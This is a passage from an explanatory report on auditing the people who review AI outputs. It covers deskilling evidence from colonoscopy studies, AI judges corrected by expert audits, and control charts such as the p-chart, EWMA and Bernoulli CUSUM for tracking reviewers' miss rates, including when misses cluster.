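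The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who thinks the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

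The later patients were also slightly younger and included more men. The study adjusted for age and sex, but in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) expects that some confounding remains. She notes that the study does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

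These objections matter because the detection rate has the same weakness as an override rate. It depends on how many patients have an adenoma and how many of those patients the doctor identifies. A drop from 28.4% to 22.4% could mean that doctors identified a fifth fewer of the patients with adenomas, or that a fifth fewer patients had any. In a reply published alongside letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

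Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of colonoscopies before using AI and in 30.0% after they stopped using it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their study measured their unaided work, so the decline might be real but wear off once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result isn't conclusive either, because seven of the doctors were fairly inexperienced and their growing experience could have masked a loss of skill. Three of those seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

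Both studies measure doctors' skill without AI, not their accuracy in checking it. Neither reports a catch rate, which here would be the share of polyps missed by the AI system that the doctor found. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, distinguish deferring to a wrong suggestion, which is a failure of judgement in the moment, from losing unaided skill, which happens slowly as doctors practise a task less. A doctor could have either problem without the other, so the researchers recommend separate audits of work with and without AI, and regular sessions with the AI system off.

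### Delay, cost and bias compared

The three sources of reference answers fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use more than one.

| Source | Delay | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second review | Days | A full repeat of each sampled review, plus an expert for disagreements | Counts errors that both reviewers overlook as correct, so the catch rate looks too high |
| Random audit that includes approvals | Days to weeks | Expert time, at about 119 approvals per miss in the running example | Repeats the auditor's own mistakes; misleads if the weights are wrong |
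| Later outcomes | Weeks to years | Linking each outcome to the original decision and reviewer | Leaves out misses that nobody notices or reports, and makes recent work look too good |

Random audits are usually the best of these methods for tracking a reviewer's accuracy from month to month, because they cover approvals and do not depend on anyone complaining. Second reviews suit decisions that an organisation wants to correct before they take effect. Outcomes emerge too slowly to serve as an early warning, but they can reveal kinds of error that neither reviewers nor auditors thought to look for.

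### Extending expert audits with an AI judge

An organisation can audit only as many approvals as its experts have time for. An AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria, can read every approval. The insurer could give a judge every approved claim and ask whether the payment was right.

An AI judge's verdicts are a poor substitute for reference answers. In research cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, eight designs of AI judge were good at spotting added or altered content in medical notes but did little better than chance at spotting that a fact had been removed. In another study, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A judge may also be prone to the same errors as the AI system whose work the reviewers check, and then it will approve wrong outputs that the reviewers also approved.

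Prediction-powered estimation uses the judge without trusting it. The judge scores every case, experts score a random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the judge's total. With a verdict of 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one:

estimated share wrong = judge's average on all cases + average of (expert − judge) on the audited cases

Suppose the judge flags 1.0% of the team's 9,490 approvals. Experts audit a random sample of 1,000 approvals and find errors in 0.8%, while the judge flagged 1.1% of the same sample. The estimated error rate for all the approvals is 1.0 + (0.8 − 1.1) = 0.7%, or about 66 misses. This correction removes the bias of a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient, but it requires a random sample and experts who are right.

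The judge helps more when it disagrees with the experts less often. If it missed one of the 8 errors in the sample and wrongly flagged 4 correct approvals, the estimate would be about as precise as an audit of 1,600 cases by experts alone. If it wrongly flagged 20, the estimate would be less precise than the experts' estimate from the same 1,000 cases, and the insurer would do better to give the judge less weight or ignore it. As a rule of thumb, when errors are rare, the judge improves the estimate only if it disagrees with the experts less often than the experts find errors. With errors in 0.8% of approvals, few judges are likely to be that good. Prediction-powered estimation is more promising for streams where wrong approvals are common.

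glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistical software library, applies the method to a simulated AI assistant. Each week a judge checks 100 conversations for hallucinations and people check 20 of them. The team wants an alarm if the true rate exceeds 30%. When the true rate stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, a fresh confidence interval every week produced four false alarms, because every new test is another chance to be wrong. A method designed for repeated checking produced none. But when the rate climbed slowly, this method raised its alarm only in week 38, 20 weeks after the true rate had passed 30%, and by then the rate was about 55%. One reason is that it averages all the weeks since the start, so early good results dilute later bad ones.

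### Charting disagreement between the judge and clinicians

In November 2026, Abou Mrad and colleagues proposed tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited cases. They would plot the disagreements on a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart, which adds up departures from the expected level. An investigation would follow if the total crossed a limit. Their perspective paper presents no new data. The method is meant to check the judge and the clinical AI system, not the people who review the system's outputs.

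An organisation could plot disagreement between a judge and its human reviewers in the same way, but the chart would not show why disagreement had changed. Suppose clinicians and a judge disagree on 2% of routine notes and 12% of complex ones. If the share of complex notes rises from 10% to 30%, overall disagreement rises from 3% to 5%, even though the clinicians and the judge work as before. The table lists checks that can help separate the possible causes.

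| What changed | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The vendor updates the underlying model, or someone revises the criteria | Have the judge score a fixed set of cases with known answers again |
| The clinicians | They become less careful, or new staff apply a stricter standard | Give them some previously scored cases again, unlabelled |
| The cases | A clinic starts to send more complex patients | Compare disagreement within each type of case |
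| The clinical AI system | An update makes it leave out follow-up instructions | Have experts who see neither verdict review fresh outputs |

Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest testing the judge on the fixed set but warn that old cases cannot show whether it still works on current ones, so clinicians need to review fresh cases too. A fall in disagreement between the judge and clinicians also needs an explanation, because if the software starts to display the judge's verdict before clinicians give their own, they will probably agree with it more often, including when it is wrong.

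## Control charts for a reviewer's miss rate

Planted cases and audits produce only a few results at a time. Suppose a team that normally misses four of every 20 planted errors misses seven this week. Its manager has to decide whether something is wrong or the team was unlucky. A team with a true miss rate of 20% will miss seven or more in about one week in 12, so one such week is weak evidence of a problem. A control chart plots results in order and shows a limit, set in advance, beyond which somebody investigates.

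Walter Shewhart developed control charts for factories in the 1920s, and hospitals later adopted them. Published charts of people who review AI outputs are hard to find, if any exist. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), for example, examines which AI outputs reach human reviewers in public services but does not test how well the reviewers perform. The evidence on how charts perform comes from simulations and medical care, so applying it to AI review is an extrapolation. The same arithmetic applies, because whether a reviewer misses an error is a yes-or-no result, like whether a patient has a complication after surgery.

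As in the earlier example, the insurer plants 20 errors a week across its team, and the usual miss rate is 20%. It wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 40%.

### The baseline period

Every chart needs a baseline period of acceptable performance, from which the organisation sets the limits. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) argue in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* that researchers pay too little attention to this stage, even though it is when people learn most about a process. The organisation puts past results in time order, checks that the miss rate was stable, and only then estimates it.

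When calculating the baseline miss rate, an organization may exclude a bad week only if it has found and fixed the cause, such as a software fault that showed reviewers the wrong claim files. Other bad weeks have to stay in, because dropping them would make the baseline too low and ordinary weeks would later set off alarms.

A baseline shows past performance, which may not have been good enough. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, the share of newborns in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from 0.86% to 0.44% after staff trained for emergencies. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) uses the years after the training as its baseline, so that a return to the old rate would count as worse performance. An insurer that retrains its reviewers should also start a new baseline afterwards.

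### The p-chart

The simplest chart for a miss rate is Shewhart's p-chart, which plots the share of planted errors missed each week. With a baseline miss rate p₀ and n planted errors a week, the usual limits are:

p₀ ± 3 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) ÷ n)

For the insurer, the square root is 0.089, so the upper limit is 47%. The lower limit would be negative, so this chart cannot signal an improvement. It takes at least ten misses out of 20 to cross the upper limit. If the miss rate stays at 20%, this happens by chance about once in 386 weeks. At 40%, it happens in 24% of weeks, so the alarm comes after about four weeks on average.

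The factor of 3 is a convention. With so few cases, the insurer can instead use the binomial distribution to choose how many misses trigger an alarm. Setting the threshold at nine misses gives one false alarm every 100 weeks on average and detects the rise to 40% in about two and a half weeks.

The p-chart treats each week separately. If the team missed seven of 20 in four consecutive weeks, the chart would not signal a change, even though the probability of four such weeks in a row would be only about one in 18,000 if the team's miss rate had not changed.

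### The EWMA chart

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart combines the weeks. It starts at the baseline and updates after each week:

new average = λ × this week's miss rate + (1 − λ) × old average

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the reviewer's threshold in signal detection theory. With λ = 0.2, this week counts for 20% of the average, last week for 16% and the week before for about 13%. Once the chart has run for some weeks, its upper limit is:

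p₀ + L × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) ÷ n) × √(λ ÷ (2 − λ))

L plays the same role as the 3 in the p-chart. With L = 3, the insurer's limit is 28.9%. It can be so much lower than the p-chart's 47% because an average over several weeks varies less. If the team now misses seven of 20 every week, the average rises from 20% to 23%, 25.4%, 27.3%, 28.9% and 30.1%, and it crosses the limit in the fifth week. (The fourth value is just under the limit before rounding.)

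A smaller λ smooths the EWMA more and is better for detecting small, lasting changes, while a larger λ reacts faster to big jumps. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the EWMA as easier to understand than the CUSUM but ad hoc. The CUSUM is derived from a statistical argument about what a decline should look like.

### Deriving the Bernoulli CUSUM

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence case by case. The Bernoulli CUSUM is the version for yes-or-no results, which statisticians call Bernoulli trials. To derive it, suppose first that the reviewers' miss rate is either 20% or 40%. A miss is then twice as likely under the higher rate (0.4 against 0.2). A catch is three quarters as likely (0.6 against 0.8). Multiplying these ratios over a series of cases gives the likelihood ratio, which shows how much better a miss rate of 40% explains the results than one of 20%. Taking logarithms turns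 the multiplication into addition:

- a miss adds ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = ln(2) = 0.693
- a catch adds ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) = −0.288

The insurer doesn't know when a decline might have begun. The chart therefore has to consider every possible starting case, add up the weights from there to the latest case, and use the largest total. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) states the CUSUM in this form, with an alarm when the largest total reaches a limit. Nobody needs to calculate all the totals, because a simple rule gives the same alarms:

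new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + weight of the latest case)

The chart resets the sum to zero whenever it would fall below zero, because the recent cases then favour the baseline and any decline is best assumed to start with the next case. Without this reset, earlier good results would hide later bad ones. After 1,000 cases at a miss rate of 20%, the sum would be about −92, and reviewers could then miss 40% of errors for almost 900 cases before the sum returned to zero.

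The table follows six planted errors.

| Case | Result | Weight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | −0.288 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Caught | −0.288 | 0.405 |
| 4 | Missed | +0.693 | 1.099 |
| 5 | Missed | +0.693 | 1.792 |
| 6 | Caught | −0.288 | 1.504 |

With a limit of 5, an alarm takes at least eight cases, and it comes that soon only if all eight are misses. More often the sum climbs unevenly over several dozen cases. It tends to rise when the miss rate is above 29% and fall when the rate is below that. When the sum reaches 5, the results since it was last zero are about 148 times as likely at a miss rate of 40% as at 20%. This does not mean that a decline is 148 times as likely as not, because the method considers many possible starting points and each new case adds another chance of a false alarm.

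If both rates are right and the cases are independent, no other chart with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM, as Moustakides proved in 1986. A reviewer's miss rate will rarely jump from exactly 20% to exactly 40%, so the proof is a reason to consider the CUSUM but doesn't guarantee that it works best in practice.

### Setting the alarm limit

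The average run length is the expected number of scored cases before an alarm. It should be long while reviewers work as usual and short after a decline. For a limit h, the standard approximations for this design are:

- cases between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) ÷ 0.0915
- cases to detect the rise to 40% ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h)) ÷ 0.1046

Each divisor is the average weight per case, ignoring the sign. That average is −0.0915 at a miss rate of 20% (0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.288) and 0.1046 at 40%.

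| Limit | Cases between false alarms | Weeks between false alarms | Cases to detect 40% | Weeks to detect 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 9 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 540 | 27 | 29 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1,560 | 78 | 38 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 4,330 | 217 | 48 | 2.4 |

Raising the limit by one makes false alarms occur roughly a third as often and adds only about ten cases, or half a week, to the delay, so a somewhat higher limit makes sense if false alarms are a nuisance.

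These approximations ignore overshoot. A miss adds 0.693 to the sum, so the sum usually lands beyond the limit instead of exactly on it. Allowing for this at a limit of 5 gives about 2,350 cases between false alarms and 42 cases to detect the decline. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives two even cruder rules. The average number of cases between false alarms always exceeds e^h, here 148, and the delay is roughly the limit divided by the average rise per case, here 48.

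In *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) simulated a Bernoulli CUSUM for the same change from 20% to 40%. With a limit that allowed 500 to 600 cases between false alarms, the chart took about 26 cases to detect the change, close to the 29 cases in the table for a limit of 4.

The time between false alarms varies widely. Even when it averages 78 weeks, a team whose miss rate has not changed has about a 50% chance of a false alarm within a year. For this reason, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, prefer to choose the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period. They simulate many series of results without a decline, record the highest sum in each, and set the limit so that only 5% of the series would cross it.

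By the simple approximation, a limit of 7.5 would lower the insurer's yearly false alarm probability to about 5%. The insurer would then need 62 cases instead of 38 to detect the decline, which would take just over a week longer. The team in the running example would miss eight more genuine errors in each week of delay, so the higher limit would lead to about ten more missed errors per decline. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much those errors cost and how much work a false alarm creates.

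### When the CUSUM beats a weekly count

The CUSUM detects a doubling of the miss rate only slightly faster than a well-designed p-chart, but its advantage is greater for smaller changes. The table compares the average number of weeks to an alarm for a p-chart with an alarm at nine misses and for the CUSUM with a limit of 5, ignoring overshoot.

| True miss rate | p-chart | Bernoulli CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
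| 20% (no decline) | 100 | 78 |
| 25% | 24 | 16 |
| 30% | 9 | 6 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Allowing for overshoot, the CUSUM figures become roughly 118, 20, 6.5 and 2.1 weeks, so the CUSUM would give fewer false alarms than the p-chart and still detect every decline sooner. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend combining a Shewhart chart with a CUSUM or EWMA, because Shewhart charts are better at detecting large or brief disturbances, such as a single Friday on which reviewers approve everything.

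### One chart for the team or one for each reviewer

Suppose that ten reviewers share the 20 planted errors, so each sees two a week. If each has a separate chart with a limit of 5, a reviewer whose miss rate rises to 40% still needs about 38 scored cases to set off an alarm. At two cases a week, that takes about 19 weeks. The team chart would detect the same decline in all ten reviewers in about two weeks. (In a team of five, with four planted errors a week each, a separate chart would take nine or ten weeks.)

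Separate charts are still faster when only one reviewer declines. The team's miss rate then rises only from 20% to 22%, and the team chart takes about 750 cases, or 38 weeks, to detect the change by the same approximation. By then it might well have raised a false alarm. The 19-week delay on a separate chart also does limited harm, because one reviewer among ten handles only a tenth of the team's errors. About 15 extra genuine errors get through in that time, as many as get through in two weeks when the whole team declines.

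The insurer can use both a team chart and separate charts for each reviewer. The team chart will pick up causes that affect everyone, such as a new productivity target or a change to the review screen. The separate charts can show over several months which reviewers may need help, but they can't protect customers from a sudden lapse.

Hospitals face the same problem of scale. One indicator in the study by Hubig and colleagues was the share of patients in Bavaria who waited more than 24 hours for surgery after a hip fracture. Its baseline of about 20% is close to the insurer's miss rate. In simulations, charts for hospitals with seven patients a year missed most declines in quality. At best, the charts for the hip-fracture indicator had a 99% chance of detecting within a year that the odds of a long wait had tripled, which is a rise from 19% to about 42% of patients. The largest simulated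 hospitals had 105 patients a year, about the number of planted errors that a reviewer sees at two a week.

When the team applied the charts to real data, 23 of the 163 hospitals had at least one alarm. With a 5% false alarm probability, about eight would have had one even if every hospital had stayed at the baseline rate. Some of the other alarms probably reflected real problems, but the charts alone can't show which.

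More charts usually bring more false alarms. The ten separate charts together produce a false alarm about every 78 weeks, the same as the team chart, but only because each receives so few cases. An insurer might also chart false overrides, review time and several types of claim. If it ran 30 charts and each gave a false alarm every 78 weeks, it would have to investigate one every two or three weeks. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise setting the limits with the overall false alarm rate in mind, and deciding beforehand which alarms take priority. Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases for each chart, as Sibanda and Sibanda point out, so small declines become harder to detect.

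### Slow drift

The CUSUM's weights assume a sudden step from 20% to 40%, but lost skill or growing trust would probably raise the miss rate gradually. Suppose it rises by one percentage point a week. The CUSUM tends to fall until the miss rate passes 29%, which takes nine weeks. If the results followed the true rate exactly, the sum would reach 5 and trigger the alarm in week 16, with the miss rate at 36%. Chance variation will often trigger it earlier.

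A chart designed to detect a smaller change responds sooner to slow drift. With 30% as the target, a miss adds 0.405 and a catch subtracts 0.134, and a limit of about 3.8 gives the same 1,560 cases between false alarms. This chart starts to climb when the miss rate passes 25%, and under the same slow drift it would reach its limit in week 13. It needs 42 cases instead of 38 to detect a sudden jump to 40%. If gradual decline is the main worry, the insurer loses little by choosing the lower target, but it shouldn't set the target so low that the chart responds to changes nobody would act on.

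Updating the baseline can hide a slow drift. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend checking regularly whether the baseline still fits, since processes change for legitimate reasons. But if the insurer recalculates the baseline every quarter from the latest results, a team whose miss rate rises by two points a quarter will always look close to normal. Comparing each new baseline with the original would reveal the trend.

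### When the baseline is wrong

The worked design treats the 20% miss rate as known, but an estimate based on 100 planted errors could easily be off by five percentage points. If the true rate had been 25% all along, the chart would give a false alarm about every 16 weeks instead of every 78. If it had been 15%, false alarms would be very rare, but the chart would need about 110 cases, or nearly six weeks, to detect a doubling to 30%.

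Ross and colleagues simulated the effect of designing a CUSUM chart for the wrong rates. They set up the chart to detect a change from 30% to 50% and gave it data that changed from 20% to 40%. The chart took 80 cases to detect the change, three times as long as a correctly designed chart.

They also propose a method that needs no baseline estimate. It splits the results into "before" and "after" at every possible point, compares the miss rates on the two sides with Fisher's exact test, and raises an alarm if the largest difference crosses a limit. When the change came after 300 cases, the method took 28 cases to detect it, almost as few as a CUSUM set up with perfect knowledge. When the change came after only 50 cases, it took 63 to 68. At 20 planted errors a week, 300 cases take 15 weeks to collect, so even this method needs a long period of steady work before it performs well.

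A poorly estimated baseline is a bigger problem when errors are rare. In *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013) found that it affected the CUSUM more than a simpler Shewhart-type chart. They conclude that a low baseline rate may require an unrealistically large sample, and recommend a Bayesian estimate that also uses practitioners' existing knowledge. A chart of planted errors is less affected than a chart of audited approvals, because audited approvals contain very few misses.

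### Repeated significance tests and confidence sequences

A manager without a control chart might run an ordinary significance test every Friday and investigate whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. With 20 planted errors and a baseline miss rate of 20%, the manager would investigate after eight or more misses. A team whose miss rate hasn't changed reaches eight in only about 3% of weeks, but has an 82% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, warn against the equivalent habit in hospitals, where managers repeatedly draw funnel plots to compare hospitals' failure rates over a fixed period. Repeated testing also caused the weekly false alarms in glide's simulated AI assistant.

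A confidence sequence is an alternative that allows repeated checking. It gives a new interval after every result, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only for a single check planned in advance.

In one simple version, the interval after n scored cases with x misses contains every miss rate at which the probability of exactly x misses is greater than 1 ÷ (20 × (n + 1)). This rule comes from another likelihood ratio, which divides the average likelihood over all possible miss rates by the likelihood at one particular rate. The ratio starts at 1, and if that rate is the true one, it has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. The interval leaves out the rates for which the ratio has reached 20.

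| Planted errors | Missed | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% | 9% to 35% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% | 14% to 27% |

The intervals are wider so that the insurer can check them at any time. The insurer could raise an alarm when the whole interval lies above 20%. If the true rate never exceeded 20%, the chance of a false alarm would be at most 5% over the life of the chart, whereas a CUSUM is certain to give one eventually.

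But this version estimates a single miss rate from all the results since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a later rise, as in glide's simulation. Suppose the team misses 20% of its first 400 planted errors and 40% after that. If the results followed those rates exactly, the alarm would come after about 170 further cases, or nearly nine weeks, compared with two weeks for the CUSUM. A confidence sequence is therefore better for showing whether a new team or review process meets a standard, while the CUSUM is better for detecting that an established team has got worse.

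### Four charts compared in Michigan

A group of urology practices in Michigan wanted to know which chart would show soonest if doctors started ordering unnecessary bone scans again. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (Inadomi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) compared four charts by simulation. After the practices received guidelines, the share of low-risk patients scanned unnecessarily fell from 11.4% to 5.9%. The simulation used 5.9% as the baseline and 11.4% as the worsened rate, with 26 patients a quarter. The team gave every chart a 10% chance of a false alarm over five years and ran each one 10,000 times. The weighted binomial CUSUM resembles the Bernoulli version but adds up results by quarter instead of by patient.

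| Chart | Average quarters to alarm | Patients seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| EWMA | 5.5 | 143 |
| Bernoulli CUSUM | 6.7 | 174 |
| Weighted binomial CUSUM | 7.2 | 187 |
| p-chart | 23.0 | 598 |

The p-chart took almost six years to detect the rise in unnecessary scans, but for the insurer it performs nearly as well as the CUSUM because the change is larger relative to the standard error. The rise in scans was only about 1.2 times the standard error of a quarterly result, whereas a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40% is 2.2 times the standard error of a weekly one. An organisation that has few scored cases per period, or worries about small declines, should therefore not rely on a p-chart alone.

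The EWMA's lead over the CUSUM is less certain to carry over. Every simulated decline was present from the first patient. Zwetsloot and colleagues distrust such tests because real declines usually begin after a chart has been running for a while, and some charts that do well in one situation do badly in the other. The simulation also represented only one typical practice, with the same number of patients every quarter. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* cites another comparison of four charts, by Neuburger and colleagues, that emphasised how quickly the CUSUM detects rises in adverse events.

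Inadomi and colleagues also preferred the EWMA because doctors would find it easier to read. The EWMA shows a rate they can compare with their target, while a CUSUM of 3.7 means nothing to someone who hasn't studied the method. An insurer that wants to share its charts with reviewers could show them the EWMA and run the CUSUM in the background.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm shows only that the results have become hard to reconcile with the baseline. In the Southmead study, the chart for first-time mothers gave two alarms in 2005, after 755 and 1,387 deliveries. Its limit was set to give a false alarm every 1,730 deliveries on average, and there were almost 2,000 such deliveries that year, so one of the two alarms could easily have been due to chance. The rate for the whole year was 0.81%, above the group's baseline of 0.60%. The charts were reconstructed from old records, so nobody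 could have investigated the alarms at the time.

Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking the accuracy of the data before looking for any other cause. The insurer would confirm the reference answers to the planted errors that reviewers missed, and check whether the latest batch was harder than earlier ones. If neither check finds a problem, the last time the CUSUM was at zero gives a rough estimate of when the decline began. The insurer can start rechecking genuine approvals from that date.

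After an alarm, insurers usually reset the sum to zero. Hubig and colleagues caution that this makes sense only if somebody has found and fixed the problem. Otherwise, the insurer can restart the sum partway to the limit, so the next alarm comes sooner if reviewers are still missing too many errors.

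## When successive reviews are correlated

The control charts described so far treat results as independent, meaning that one miss does not make the next more likely. In practice, misses often come in clusters, and a cluster can push a chart over its limit even when the reviewers' average miss rate has not changed. People who investigate many of these false alarms will start to ignore the chart.

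The evidence on successive decisions comes from studies of judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and the evidence on charts comes from simulations and industrial statistics. None of it measures how strongly misses cluster among people who review AI outputs.

### Why misses cluster

Fatigue late in a shift is one cause of this correlation. In the earlier example of a team that misses 10% of errors in the morning and 30% in the afternoon, a miss probably happened in the afternoon, so the next error is more likely to be missed too. Any two results from the same half-day have a correlation of about 0.06. If mind wandering causes misses, it would produce shorter clusters, perhaps a few cases long.

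Similar cases also tend to arrive together. After a storm, an insurer may receive a hundred claims for water damage in two days, many of them subject to an exclusion that handlers often overlook. The miss rate rises while handlers review these claims and then falls, even though they have not changed how they work.

If an update makes an AI model misread one clause, the model will propose the same kind of wrong payment for every claim that depends on that clause. A handler who doesn't notice the first wrong payment probably won't notice the tenth, and colleagues with the same training probably won't either. Ten misses then reflect a single gap in the handlers' knowledge, so the insurer could reasonably count them as one.

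All these causes of clustering affect audits of real approvals. Planted cases are also subject to clustering from fatigue, but they avoid most of the clustering from batches and repeated faults because an event such as a storm does not change which errors the insurer plants.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

One judgement can also influence the next. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found a negative correlation between successive decisions in three groups of professionals. A decision in one direction made the same decision slightly less likely on the next case.

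The data covered 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 American immigration judges. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges took them in order of arrival, so a judge's previous decision should not have predicted the next one. Yet judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case, and up to 3.3 points less likely in the groups of cases where the effect was strongest. After two grants in a row, the drop was 5.5 points, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46*.

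The loan officers took part in an experiment in India, in which researchers shuffled the loan files and knew the true quality of each loan. Officers with moderate approval rates and flat pay decided up to 9% of files differently because of their previous decision. Stronger rewards for accuracy and more time spent on a file weakened the effect. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike, even when the ball arrived in the same place. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the right call is less obvious.

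Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a streak is unlikely to continue. After a strong case, the decision-maker expects a weak one. The researchers could not rule out a contrast effect, in which a case looks weaker because the one before it was strong.

The loan officers' work is the closest to AI review, but they judged the files themselves instead of checking an AI's output. The study also measured correlation between decisions, not between misses. If the pattern carries over, a handler who has just rejected one output will approve the next too readily, so in a run of AI errors, handlers would tend to alternate between catching and missing them.

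The effect is probably small for reviewers who override only 5% of outputs, since it was strongest among judges who granted about half their cases. It would also be hard to detect, because only about one of the insurer's 20 planted errors a week comes right after an override.

### A two-state model of clustered misses

The simplest model of clustering has two states, caught and missed, and the chance of a miss depends only on the previous result. In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds (2008) describe this model with two numbers, the long-run miss rate p and the correlation r between neighbouring results.

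- chance of a miss after a catch = p × (1 − r)
- chance of a miss after a miss = p + r × (1 − p)

With p at 20% and r at 0.2, the chance of a miss is 16% after a catch and 36% after a miss. Over a long series, the reviewer still misses 20% of errors.

In this model, the correlation fades quickly with distance. Results that are k places apart have a correlation of rᵏ, so with r at 0.2 it is 0.04 two places apart and 0.008 three places apart. Each result has neighbours on both sides, so clustering multiplies the variance of an average over many results by:

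1 + 2 × (r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)

The table applies the model to 100 planted errors at a miss rate of 20%. The last column shows how many independent results would give an equally precise estimate.

| Correlation r | Chance of a miss after a catch | Chance of a miss after a miss | Variance factor | Equivalent independent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 22% | 12% | 0.82 | 122 |
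| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 28% | 1.22 | 82 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 36% | 1.5 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 60% | 3 | 33 |

If reviewers missed 20 of 100 planted errors, the ordinary 95% interval for their miss rate would be 13% to 29%. If r is 0.2, the interval should be wider, about 12% to 31%. Negative correlation makes the estimate more precise, because catches and misses balance out sooner.

### How correlation multiplies false alarms

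Clustering widens the interval somewhat, but it makes the rare extremes that trigger alarms much more common. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated the effect for a process with a normal defect rate of 1%. They used an ordinary Bernoulli CUSUM tuned to detect a rise to 2.5%, and a p-chart that gives an alarm at five defects in a block of 100. The table shows the average number of observations between false alarms, with defects described as misses.

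| Correlation r | Chance of a miss after a miss | Bernoulli CUSUM | p-chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 29,249 | 29,135 |
| 0.05 | 6.0% | 18,465 | 16,957 |
| 0.10 | 10.9% | 12,661 | 11,200 |
| 0.20 | 20.8% | 6,988 | 6,000 |
| 0.50 | 50.5% | 2,271 | 1,925 |

A correlation of 0.10 between successive reviews more than doubles the CUSUM's false alarms, and a correlation of 0.20 roughly quadruples them. When misses are rare, even a correlation of 0.10 makes a miss about 11 times as likely straight after another miss.

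The 1% rate is close to the 0.8% of approvals that are wrong in the running example. An insurer that audits 200 approvals a week and charts the results would expect a false alarm about every 146 weeks if misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.20 between neighbouring audited approvals, it would get one about every 35 weeks.

Correlation would also make false alarms more frequent on the chart of planted errors. With a normal miss rate of 20% and a limit of 5, the average time between false alarms was 78 weeks. By a similar approximation, it falls to about 33 weeks when r is 0.1 and 17 weeks when r is 0.2.

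### Wider limits or a CUSUM built on the model

The most direct remedy is to raise the alarm limit until false alarms are as rare as intended. For the insurer's CUSUM with r at 0.2, the limit would go from 5 to about 7. The chart would then need about 55 planted errors instead of 38 to detect a rise in the miss rate to 40%, which delays detection by nearly a week.

An EWMA needs a similar adjustment. For a correlation r between neighbouring weekly miss rates and an EWMA weight of λ, the distance between the baseline and the limit grows by the square root of:

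(1 + (1 − λ) × r) ÷ (1 − (1 − λ) × r)

With λ at 0.2 and a correlation of 0.3 between weeks, the insurer's limit rises from 28.9% to 31.4%.

Mousavi and Reynolds propose a different CUSUM, which weights each result using the two-state model. The table shows the weights for the insurer's planted errors when r is 0.2 and the change to detect is a rise from 20% to 40%.

| Previous result | Latest result | Ordinary weight | Weight from the two-state model |
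|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | Caught | −0.288 | −0.211 |
| Caught | Missed | +0.693 | +0.693 |
| Missed | Caught | −0.288 | −0.288 |
| Missed | Missed | +0.693 | +0.368 |

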